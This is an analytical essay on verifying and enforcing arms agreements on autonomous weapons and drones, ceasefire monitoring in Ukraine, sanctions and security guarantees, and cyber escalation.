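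American and Soviet negotiators eventually found a partial solution for missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower checks. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar device that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

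### Drones from civilian factories

A factory sensor works only if it can detect a difference between the banned product and the permitted one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine when this is likely for technology with both civilian and military uses. They consider how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Wider use means an inspector will learn more about matters outside the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

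| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that mostly avoid inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

The number of uses a technology has affects whether states can accept inspections of it, as with nuclear plants. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors. They could still accept inspections because a reactor reveals almost nothing about an army's tanks or aircraft, and because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

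Drones have neither advantage. If inspectors found 5,000 quadcopters in a factory, they could not tell from the machines alone whether the buyers would be farmers or soldiers. To find out, they would have to examine orders, software and deliveries. They would then learn how many drones the country could make in a war, which suppliers it depended on and where to aim missiles or saboteurs. They might also learn enough about motors and batteries to help a foreign competitor. A state expecting an invasion would be foolish to give its likely attacker that information.

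Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, though the term may be too strong. Their category includes motor vehicles, which governments may have had little wish to limit anyway, so the lack of a treaty on them is weak evidence that inspection problems prevented one. A technology can also leave the dead zone. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still used large open sites, so American analysts could tell them apart.

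States could create a similar difference on purpose. A treaty could require armies to keep armed robots at declared depots and treat any armed robot found elsewhere as a breach. This would work fairly well for heavy ground robots, which have few civilian equivalents. For drones, inspectors could count every large drone in the border band, whatever its purpose, instead of inspecting factories. Farmers there would have to register their drones, which would be inconvenient but would not reveal military secrets.

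### Visits, satellites and tags

Most checks would start with a declaration. Altmann suggests that governments exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks, and accept visits to their bases. He would prefer an international organisation, like the one that inspects chemical plants, to make the visits instead of rival states. International inspectors might also ease A's fear of spying, if A trusted them not to pass on what they saw.

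Inspectors can seldom visit everything, so they have to rely on samples. Suppose A declares 200 sites, 10 of them hide extra robots, and inspectors choose 20 at random. If they always recognise a breach when they visit one, the chance that they miss all ten is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

They therefore have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. Visiting 40 sites would raise this to about 90 per cent. Three separate rounds of 20 would raise it to about 96 per cent, provided A did not move the robots between rounds.

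A could respond by hiding all the extra robots at two sites, which would cut the inspectors' chance of finding them in a single round to 19 per cent. In the province example, B needs a better than even chance of catching A, so 66 per cent would deter A but 19 per cent would not. Inspectors could also visit all 200 declared sites and find nothing if A kept its extra robots in an unlisted warehouse. They would need a right to demand visits elsewhere, and some reason to suspect a particular warehouse.

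Satellites can sometimes help check these limits. They are good at finding large objects that stay still, such as silos and shipyards, and might detect a column of robots on railway wagons. But they take images only as they pass overhead, so a state that knows their schedule can wait until they have gone. Clouds also block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites can take images through cloud but cost more.

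Tagging would let inspectors prove a breach without counting every robot. Each permitted robot would carry a numbered seal that breaks if anyone removes it, so finding one robot without a seal would be enough. If the treaty allowed 300 robots in the border band, the inspectors would issue 300 seals. The method suits expensive machines that last for years, but works much less well for small attack drones, because an army may use up thousands of them in a day.

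Inspectors could also watch the gates of factories that make heavy robots and count the chassis that leave, as they once did with missiles. But they would have to know about every factory. That was feasible for large missiles, which few plants could build, but a small drone needs only a workshop and ordinary parts.

### Proving that a person gave the order

Since inspectors cannot rule out in advance that a weapon has an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would allow remotely controlled weapons but require a person to choose each target and order each attack.

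1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device at the station turns this record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The device adds the time of the order and sends the code to a second device on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
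4. An international organisation collects the codes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses an attack, asks for the record and computes its hash again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because anyone could examine their design. The order has to come before the shot, and the code stored on the weapon shows that it was in contact with the station at the time. The method largely avoids the conflict between openness and security, since an enemy that stole all the codes would learn nothing useful from them. Altmann thinks it would add very little to the weapons' price, because armies already record their remote attacks.

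The organisation could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Random checks are far easier with records than with sites. If one attack in a hundred were autonomous, a sample of 300 records would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Altmann also suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could steer.

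But a hash proves only that a record has not changed, not that it was true to begin with. An army could film an operator pressing a button that did nothing while the weapon chose its own target. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person, and claim only that their system would make forgery difficult. Even a genuine record would not prove that the person had thought about the decision, since the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could have produced one.

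Gubrud and Altmann want a commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. A recording of the commander's screen might show whether that information was available, but not whether the commander used it.

Jamming causes a more practical problem, because a drone that loses its radio link may finish the attack by itself. A treaty would have to specify whether an order given ten seconds earlier still counts, and what happens if the drone picks a different vehicle. Many attack drones also destroy themselves and any data stored on board when they hit. Altmann proposes that they send their data back before the attack, but acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work and that nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

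The records, like the rules under discussion in Geneva, would do little to prevent an invasion. Proof of human control could help prevent battles that machines start by mistake, but B's safety depends more on how many machines A has and where it keeps them.

### Monitoring a ceasefire in Ukraine

The most detailed current plans for monitoring automated forces concern a possible ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. In *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) expects a line of contact more than 1,000 kilometres long with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. The buffer would cover about 15,000 square kilometres, and monitors would also have to watch heavy weapons well behind it. The centre's earlier estimates of the number of people needed ranged from 15,000 to 50,000 or more.

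Kemp wants to reduce that number by using several layers of sensors:

- satellites and long-range drones to watch areas far behind the line;
- cameras on masts and tethered balloons at crossings and other important places;
- radar and small drones for closer observation;
- motion, sound and vibration sensors on the ground;
- alarms around depots, to show whether anyone has moved the weapons stored there;
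- coastal radar and buoys at sea.

Each layer would make up for weaknesses in the others. People would still have to maintain the equipment, investigate incidents and talk to local residents, many of whom have good reason to fear the sound of a drone.

Vibration sensors are useful because they do not have to be near the fighting. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) describes how Norwegian researchers have used them to locate artillery and missile strikes in Ukraine from far away. An explosion sends waves through the ground at up to 8 kilometres a second and through the air at about 0.34. A station 100 kilometres away could detect the ground waves after about 13 seconds and the sound after about five minutes. Analysts can locate the explosion by comparing arrival times at several stations.

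These sensors cannot detect rifle fire or establish who was responsible for an explosion. They would also miss a robot that drove across the line without firing. For that, Dando and colleagues suggest burying fibre-optic cable, which can register nearby vehicles and footsteps when connected to the right equipment. This newer technique seems well suited to checking a ban on ground robots in a buffer zone, though it would not detect drones overhead.

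Keeping drones out would be the hardest part. Kemp would ideally ban both armies from flying drones in the buffer zone, or at least below an agreed height such as 3,000 metres. The monitors' own drones would use reserved radio channels and send a constantly changing digital signature, so that any drone without one would set off an alarm. Monitors could jam an intruder's radio link, but jamming doesn't work on drones that receive their commands through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Monitors would need radar and cameras to find these, and perhaps nets or interceptors to stop them.

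A buffer of 15 kilometres is also narrower than the drones' "kill zone" of up to 20 kilometres. Either army could attack the other across it, so the buffer would serve more to reveal an attack than to prevent one. A cheap drone without markings would be easy to disown, and someone who wanted to wreck the ceasefire could use one to frame the other side.

Europe has already tried something similar on a smaller scale. From 2014 to 2022 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a civilian monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine. About 700 field monitors covered a 420-kilometre line with help from drones, cameras and satellite images. Snipers shot out cameras, and combatants fired at drones or interfered with them. The parties also seem to have timed some activities for when the mission's satellites were not overhead. Kemp thinks combatants attacked equipment partly to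 test the monitors, since this was less risky than confronting a person. He wants a new agreement to count any such attack as a violation.

The mission was better at monitoring than at verification. Verjee and Sticher report in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* that it sometimes counted hundreds or thousands of violations in a day but did not say who had committed them. It needed Russia's approval to continue and might have lost it by naming the guilty side. Western governments then mostly condemned the Russian-backed separatists, while Russia emphasised violations by Ukraine. More observation did not bring more compliance. A new mission would need the authority to assign blame, and would do better to focus on serious violations than to count every shot.

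The OSCE mission also faced the conflict between openness and security, because the parties could easily regard a drone filming their positions as spying. Kemp, drawing on Dando and colleagues, points to a partial answer. Each side could install sensors on its own side of the line, where they would mainly detect violations by the other. Neither would have to let foreign equipment deep into its territory, although a third party would still have to combine the data and make sure that nobody had tampered with it.

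Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks monitoring can be much simpler. In a CNN interview reported in DonPress' *Зеленский сказал, как можно контролировать режим прекращения огня* (2026), he said that a local truce at Oleshky, a town near the Dnipro river, had shown that drones could record violations without a buffer zone. He said that the two sides had agreed on it quickly and that it had worked. This is encouraging, but it is one side's account of a small area where both governments wanted the shooting to stop. A truce along a whole front would give each army more to gain by cheating. Zelenskyy also said that the real obstacle was Vladimir Putin's lack of political will, which better monitoring would not fix.

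### What work on AI agreements adds

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rivals could check limits on developing and using advanced AI. It divides the problem into confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared computing. It proposes six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that examine the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

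Much of the verification technology does not exist yet or is untested against determined cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors with physical access can often do without it. They could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. A secret data centre may be hard to find, so they would also track chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because few companies make advanced chips.

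Like the rules built into chips, these methods could cover large models but not the small processor in a single drone.

Whistleblowers could help in both cases. An inspector may be unable to find a hidden autonomous mode, but the engineers who wrote it know it exists. Gubrud and Altmann would oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. If 50 people knew about a secret programme and each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent. If the government told only ten people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, and it would be lower still where informants expected to be shot.

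## Would violations be punished?

A whistleblower who revealed A's hidden robots would give B proof of cheating, but A might lose nothing. Enforcement means penalizing a violator or undoing the violation, and even excellent monitoring does neither. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in January 1961 when he asked, "after detection—what?" He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gain from cheating.

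Researchers still spend more effort on detecting violations than on what to do about them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements on AI, lists among its limitations that it does not specify how states should respond.

### What it takes to deter a violation

A state has reason to comply when the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment after detection, times the harm from the punishment, exceeds what it would gain by violating. Suppose B has a 0.9 chance of detecting A's violation, other states would then punish A with a probability of 0.3, and the punishment would do A 100 units of harm. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27, which is too small to deter A from a violation that would gain it 40. Perfect sensors would raise the expected penalty only to 30. Raising the chance of punishment to 0.5 would deter A even with the original sensors,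 because the expected penalty would be 45.

The calculation assumes that A keeps its gain even when others punish it. If they also take the gain away, A keeps it only 73 per cent of the time, and the violation is worth 0.73 × 40 − 27 = 2.2. Perfect sensors would then turn the violation into a slight loss, at −2, so undoing a violation can matter as much as punishing it.

Even fairly poor detection can be enough to remove the advantage of cheating if the other terms are strong. In a model of two countries that agree to restrain their AI development, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time can make cheating no better than cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

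Iklé expected the chance of punishment to be low. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains why. The world soon forgets a violation, and an injured government may have long-term plans that it does not want to disrupt over something it can no longer prevent. Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Governments that do not want to act can also dispute the evidence, which is easier than defending inaction. Better sensors might leave them less to dispute.

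### Armies sent to reverse an invasion

The UN Security Council has twice approved a large war to reverse an invasion. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. Within two days the Council had recommended that members help South Korea, and sixteen countries eventually sent combat troops under American command. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action.

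By October the American-led forces had pushed the invaders back out of South Korea. They then went on into North Korea to unite the country, which brought China, a great power, into the war and prolonged it by almost three years. The fighting ended in 1953, close to the original border.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon annexed it. The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion and imposed an embargo four days later. The embargo cut off more than nine-tenths of Iraq's trade, but Iraq did not withdraw. In November the Council authorised "all necessary means" if Iraq's forces had not left by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. The American-led coalition freed Kuwait by the end of February and left Saddam Hussein in power.

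Both cases show that collective force can reverse a conquest, but the conditions were unusual. Neither invader had nuclear weapons or a protector on the Council ready to veto action at the decisive moment, and the United States was willing to supply most of the outside troops. States cannot assume that all these conditions will be present if a treaty is violated.

Under the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on enforcement needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted to condemn the invasion, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Permanent members also use the veto to protect allies, and to protect themselves in disputes they have lost in court. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the International Court of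 Justice's judgment against it in favour of Nicaragua.

The veto stops the Council from ordering every state to join an embargo and from authorising military action against the violator. The victim can still defend itself, and other states can help it, under Article 51. Governments can also impose their own sanctions, and the General Assembly can condemn an invasion, as it did by 141 votes to five in March 2022. But none of these measures obliges unwilling states to take part.

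The drafters of the UN Charter accepted the veto because they feared that a Security Council vote to use force against a great power would start a world war, and they preferred inaction to that risk. Abolishing the veto would remove a legal obstacle to such a war without making anyone more willing to fight it.

### A promise to a disarmed state

When Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate action by the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose about the commitments.

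The Budapest Memorandum did not require anyone to defend Ukraine against a conventional invasion. The Americans had offered "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops. If Ukraine faced a nuclear threat, the signatories had promised only to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations it had been promised, and the Russian foreign minister refused to attend.

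Apart from Russia, the signatories broadly did what the memorandum required of them, which was very little. A state that disarms takes a risk it may be unable to reverse, so it needs others to promise what they will do as well as what they will not do.

### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though American officials had published satellite images of its build-up and warned of an invasion for weeks. *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, calls the hope that exposure would stop Vladimir Putin a fallacy of "deterrence by detection".

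Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments disagreed about when to impose sanctions. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, argued that if governments punished Russia before it invaded, it might as well go ahead. Volodymyr Zelenskyy asked what use sanctions would be once the bombs had fallen. Both objections were reasonable, and governments could have met much of each by publishing a precise list of penalties that would start on the day of an invasion.

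The penalties were large when they came. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, and banned sales of advanced chips and many other goods to Russia. At the end of 2023, the US Treasury estimated that Russia's economy was more than 5 per cent smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. But output fell by little more than 1 per cent in 2022, compared with the 8.5 per cent the International Monetary Fund had predicted. The economy then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending, before slowing sharply in 2025.

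Russia's trade changed more than its policy did. Its share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 19 per cent in 2024. Russia sold more oil to India and China, often at a discount, and Chinese companies supplied it with computer chips, navigation equipment and parts for fighter jets. The sanctions made the war more expensive and gave Western governments something to offer in a settlement, but Russia did not withdraw.

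The sanctions also failed to deter Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although Putin had said beforehand that he expected them. He therefore probably believed that the West would punish Russia, but thought the gains would outweigh the penalty. He also seems to have expected a quick victory, and a leader who misjudges the war will misjudge the penalty too. Russia's experience may still discourage other governments from invading, but this is hard to confirm because nobody can observe a war that was prevented.

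### Leaving the missile treaty

A state can also respond to a violation by abandoning its own obligations. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, the US State Department found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2017. Russia denied this, accused the United States of cheating and kept deploying the disputed missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

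Iklé would have called this a restorative measure, because it returns both sides to the position they would have been in without the treaty. He thought such measures were a weak deterrent, and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose A gains 15 from a secret missile force until B finds it, and B then builds an equal force that cancels the advantage. A loses nothing by trying except the price of the missiles.

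He wanted the injured side to go beyond restoring the balance and leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. This requires what he called a "double sacrifice," in which taxpayers pay for more weapons and everyone accepts the danger of a faster arms race. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the punisher so much.

Withdrawal also frees a violator from a treaty it no longer wants. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials also wanted to leave because China had never signed the treaty and had built many such missiles, so the withdrawal was only partly an act of enforcement.

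Withholding a future agreement has worked at least once. NIPP cites the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, as a violation that exposure did nothing to stop. But Washington also said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the dispute remained. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty, which gave Washington leverage, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the radar.

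### How the Iran snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless states act to stop them, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. The Council had suspended its sanctions under resolution 2231. Any remaining party to the deal could report that Iran was in "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto.

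In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain started the process of restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran, according to a UN meeting record. On 19 September the Security Council failed to extend the sanctions relief. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned that weekend.

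The rule worked as its designers intended, but implementing the sanctions still required cooperation. Members had to agree unanimously on a panel of experts to investigate breaches, and for a year they could not. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The sanctions formally remain, but Russia regards the matter as closed, arguing that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

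The snapback did not settle the nuclear dispute either. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026. That September, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency again referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance, as Massoud (2026) notes in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

The process began only when a government chose to start it. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits on uranium enrichment since 2019, in response to the American withdrawal the year before. The three European governments waited six years, until the snapback was about to expire. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. Any treaty with automatic penalties must specify who may start them and whether a state that has broken its own commitments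 keeps that right.

Most of the European Union's sanctions on Russia have had the opposite default. They lapse, usually after six months, unless every member government agrees to renew them, so one government can threaten to end them all. In December 2025 the EU removed the renewal requirement for Russia's frozen central bank reserves.

### The guarantees discussed for Ukraine

Ukraine's negotiators want to avoid a second Budapest Memorandum. In January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states, met in Paris with Ukraine and the United States and offered a package that would take effect after a ceasefire. The United States would lead the monitoring, and a special commission would decide who was responsible for a breach and choose the remedy. A multinational force would help rebuild the Ukrainian army. If Russia attacked again, members would have binding commitments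 to support Ukraine, but because these "may include" military capabilities, intelligence, diplomacy and sanctions, a government could meet them without sending soldiers.

In November, the American envoy Jared Kushner offered to consider a guarantee modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty. Article 5 requires members to help an ally that comes under attack, but each member decides what help is necessary. NATO makes this commitment more credible through joint commands, plans and troops in exposed countries. *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reports that American negotiators had privately refused to put troops or bases in Ukraine and had not said who would respond to an attack or how.

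Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alyona Hetmanchuk, wants those missing parts in a binding treaty. h.ua's *Союзники НАТО вимагають конкретизувати гарантії безпеки для України* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, lists her conditions: procedures for responding to an attack, an integrated command, joint war plans, equipment and units already in Ukraine, and regular exercises.

| Guarantee | Who would respond | Trigger | How automatic |
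|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | The signatories, through the Security Council | Aggression or threats with nuclear weapons | They must seek Council action, which Russia can veto |
| NATO's Article 5, for comparison | Every member | Armed attack on a member | They must help, but each chooses how |
| Paris declaration, January 2026 | The Coalition, with proposed American support | New Russian armed attack | Binding in principle, with the response left open |
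| American offer, November 2026 | Not settled | New Russian attack | Not settled |
| Ukraine's request | States bound by treaty | Armed attack | Procedures and plans agreed beforehand |

Zelenskyy said on 1 December that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options for security guarantees, as Basmat (2026) reports in *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*. Three days later the guarantees were still under discussion and no date had been set for the next talks with Russia, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Some NATO diplomats fear that if the promise were vague and the guarantors did little after a Russian attack, Russia might also doubt NATO's own Article 5.

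A harder problem Zadorozhnyy identifies is that Moscow may reject a guarantee strong enough to satisfy Kyiv. This follows from the commitment problem. A guarantee reassures Ukraine only insofar as it removes Russia's option of attacking again, and a Russian government that wants to keep that option has no reason to sign.

Foreign troops can make a response more likely without changing the text, since a government whose soldiers die in an attack will find it hard not to respond. The planned European force would stay away from the front but could return fire, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire*. The American contribution would be mostly machines. Charter 97's *US To Take Over Monitoring Of Ceasefire In Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes drones, satellites and unattended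 sensors along the line. These would provide good evidence but make a poor tripwire, because Russia could destroy them without killing an American. President Trump's decision not to bomb Iran over a lost drone in 2019 suggests how much the absence of American deaths matters.

### Automatic penalties and mistakes

Automatic penalties would raise the chance of punishment, the weakest term in the deterrence condition. In the first example, a penalty of 50 that followed detection nine times in ten would give an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5, just enough to deter a gain of 40. When governments imposed a penalty of 100 only three times in ten, the expected penalty was 27, too small to deter the same gain.

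But automatic penalties also fall on innocent states. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) shows that false accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less valuable. In the earlier inspection example, A got 65 by complying, 80 by cheating successfully and 50 if caught, so B needed a more than 50 per cent chance of catching it. Now suppose that when A complies, B wrongly accuses it one time in five and goes to war. Compliance is then worth only 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 50 = 62, so B has to catch cheating more than 60 per cent of the time. A more sensitive alarm could leave B worse off if it produced enough false accusations.

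Guarantors that decide together face the same trade-off between missing attacks and punishing mistakes. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of four states that vote on whether to retaliate. In the most favourable case, each member has an 85 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 per cent chance of doing so after a false alarm. The formulas give these results.

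| Votes needed | Response to a real attack | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | Over 99.9% | 18.5% |
| Two of four | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| Three of four | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| All four | 52.2% | Under 0.001% |
| One state decides alone | 85% | 5% |

Requiring two votes out of four gave the best balance in most of the cases Aambø tried. Unanimity, which NATO uses for its collective decisions, almost eliminates mistaken retaliation but gives an attacker nearly even odds of escaping. Aambø assumes that members make errors independently, but real allies share intelligence, so they are likely to be wrong together. A government that fears retaliation may also vote no even when it is sure of the facts. Averaged over thirteen sets of assumptions, the two-vote rule still produced a 12 per cent chance of retaliating against a state that had not attacked, which would be intolerable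 if the response were a missile strike.

Ceasefires break down too often for a severe automatic response to work. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that most have minor failures within ten days and larger ones after 65 to 193 days. A rule that restored every sanction after the first stray drone would probably be triggered within two weeks, leaving no further sanctions to deter the violator. Someone who wanted the war to resume could also trigger it deliberately by sending a drone. CSIS proposes automatic sanctions that Russia could predict, on a sliding scale that governments have approved beforehand.

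How automatic a penalty should be depends mainly on whether governments can reverse it. Fines and tariffs can start at once, while a commission investigates, because governments can repay a fine or lift a tariff if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Nobody can reverse a bombardment, so people rather than machines should decide whether to use force, even if this lets an attacker hope that they will hesitate.

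### When a great power breaks the rules

Collective force has worked against North Korea and Iraq, and the snapback was aimed at Iran. A state considering force against a nuclear power has to ask whether it would risk its own cities. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight there. The Security Council cannot act against a permanent member that objects, so it could not have ordered a response to the invasion of Ukraine or to the American capture of Nicolás Maduro. Sanctions on a great power also cost other countries more, because they trade with it more.

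States can still agree on measures that do not need the violator's consent. One is to lower the gain from a violation, which helps meet the condition as much as raising the penalty does. If friends armed B so well that A expected to gain only 25, the original expected penalty of 27 would be enough to deter A. The Paris declaration follows this logic by treating Ukraine's own army as the first line of defence. Weapons are also easier to promise than troops, and guarantors can deliver some of them before an attack, when nobody has to decide whether to risk a war.

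Great powers could also each deposit money with a neutral institution and forfeit it if arbitrators found that their forces had crossed the line. Russia's reserves abroad worked a little like such a deposit, except that nobody had agreed on the terms and Russia may not have expected to lose access to so much. A treaty could state the terms in advance. But a rich state that wanted a province badly enough might regard the deposit as the price of taking it, and after 2022 a government thinking of invading would try to bring its money home first.

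## Do cyber operations and economic pressure stay short of war?

A government that freezes a rival's money or breaks into its computers expects the rival not to respond with military force. Any peace that tolerates lesser conflict depends on this expectation. It has held so far for cyber operations, although most of the evidence comes from fairly calm periods, while economic pressure has a longer and more worrying history.

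### What rival states' hackers have done

The main source of figures on cyber operations between states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and others compile from public reports. It covers pairs of states with a history of hostility. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) uses a version with 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Just over half were espionage, and about a third were disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic. The remaining 13 per cent degraded or destroyed something on the target's networks.

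About a third of the operations drew a cyber reply within a year. Most replies were minor, and few were more severe than the original operation. (Valeriano and Jensen give 89 as both the number of replies and the number of disruptions, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.)

A later version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, none scored above six on a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death. Of these incidents, 2.8 per cent led to a concession, compared with 4.5 per cent of the 266 in the earlier version. Both percentages equal about twelve incidents, so the 167 added incidents seem to have led to no concessions.

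These figures show that rivals can hack each other for two decades without going to war over it. That does not make the next operation safe, partly because governments chose operations they thought would not start a war. Twenty-one years is also a short time to look for a rare event. If cyber operations started a war in one year out of twenty on average, there would still be a 34 per cent chance of seeing none in that period.

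In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, Fischerkeller (2021) warns that the dataset also contains no crises, a term scholars use for disputes in which war seems dangerously likely and time seems short. By one common definition, only 23 per cent of military disputes include a crisis. Fischerkeller gives this warning despite having helped develop the theory of agreed competition, which holds that everyday hacking stays limited.

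### Surveys and wargames

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack on its infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about conventional air strikes or a nuclear attack, and the scenarios varied in how much harm was done. Among respondents told that the attack had killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one.

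People therefore seem to judge a cyberattack less harshly than a physical attack that kills as many people. But 42 per cent would still give a president a lot of support for bombing. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine how they would feel after such a cyberattack, since none had ever killed thousands of people.

Other surveys suggest when this restraint weakens. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but will support a stronger response as deaths and economic damage increase. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation fell as the government became less sure who was responsible. This caution could prevent a war against the wrong country, but it also helps attackers who hide well.

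Jensen and Valeriano conclude in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019) that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without using military force. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers.

Fischerkeller objects that the experiment could not show this. Participants first said whether they wanted to calm the crisis, match the other side or escalate, and then chose from responses that the researchers had already sorted into those categories. People who wanted calm often picked the cyber options labelled as calming. The experiment did not test whether the targeted country would also have found them calming.

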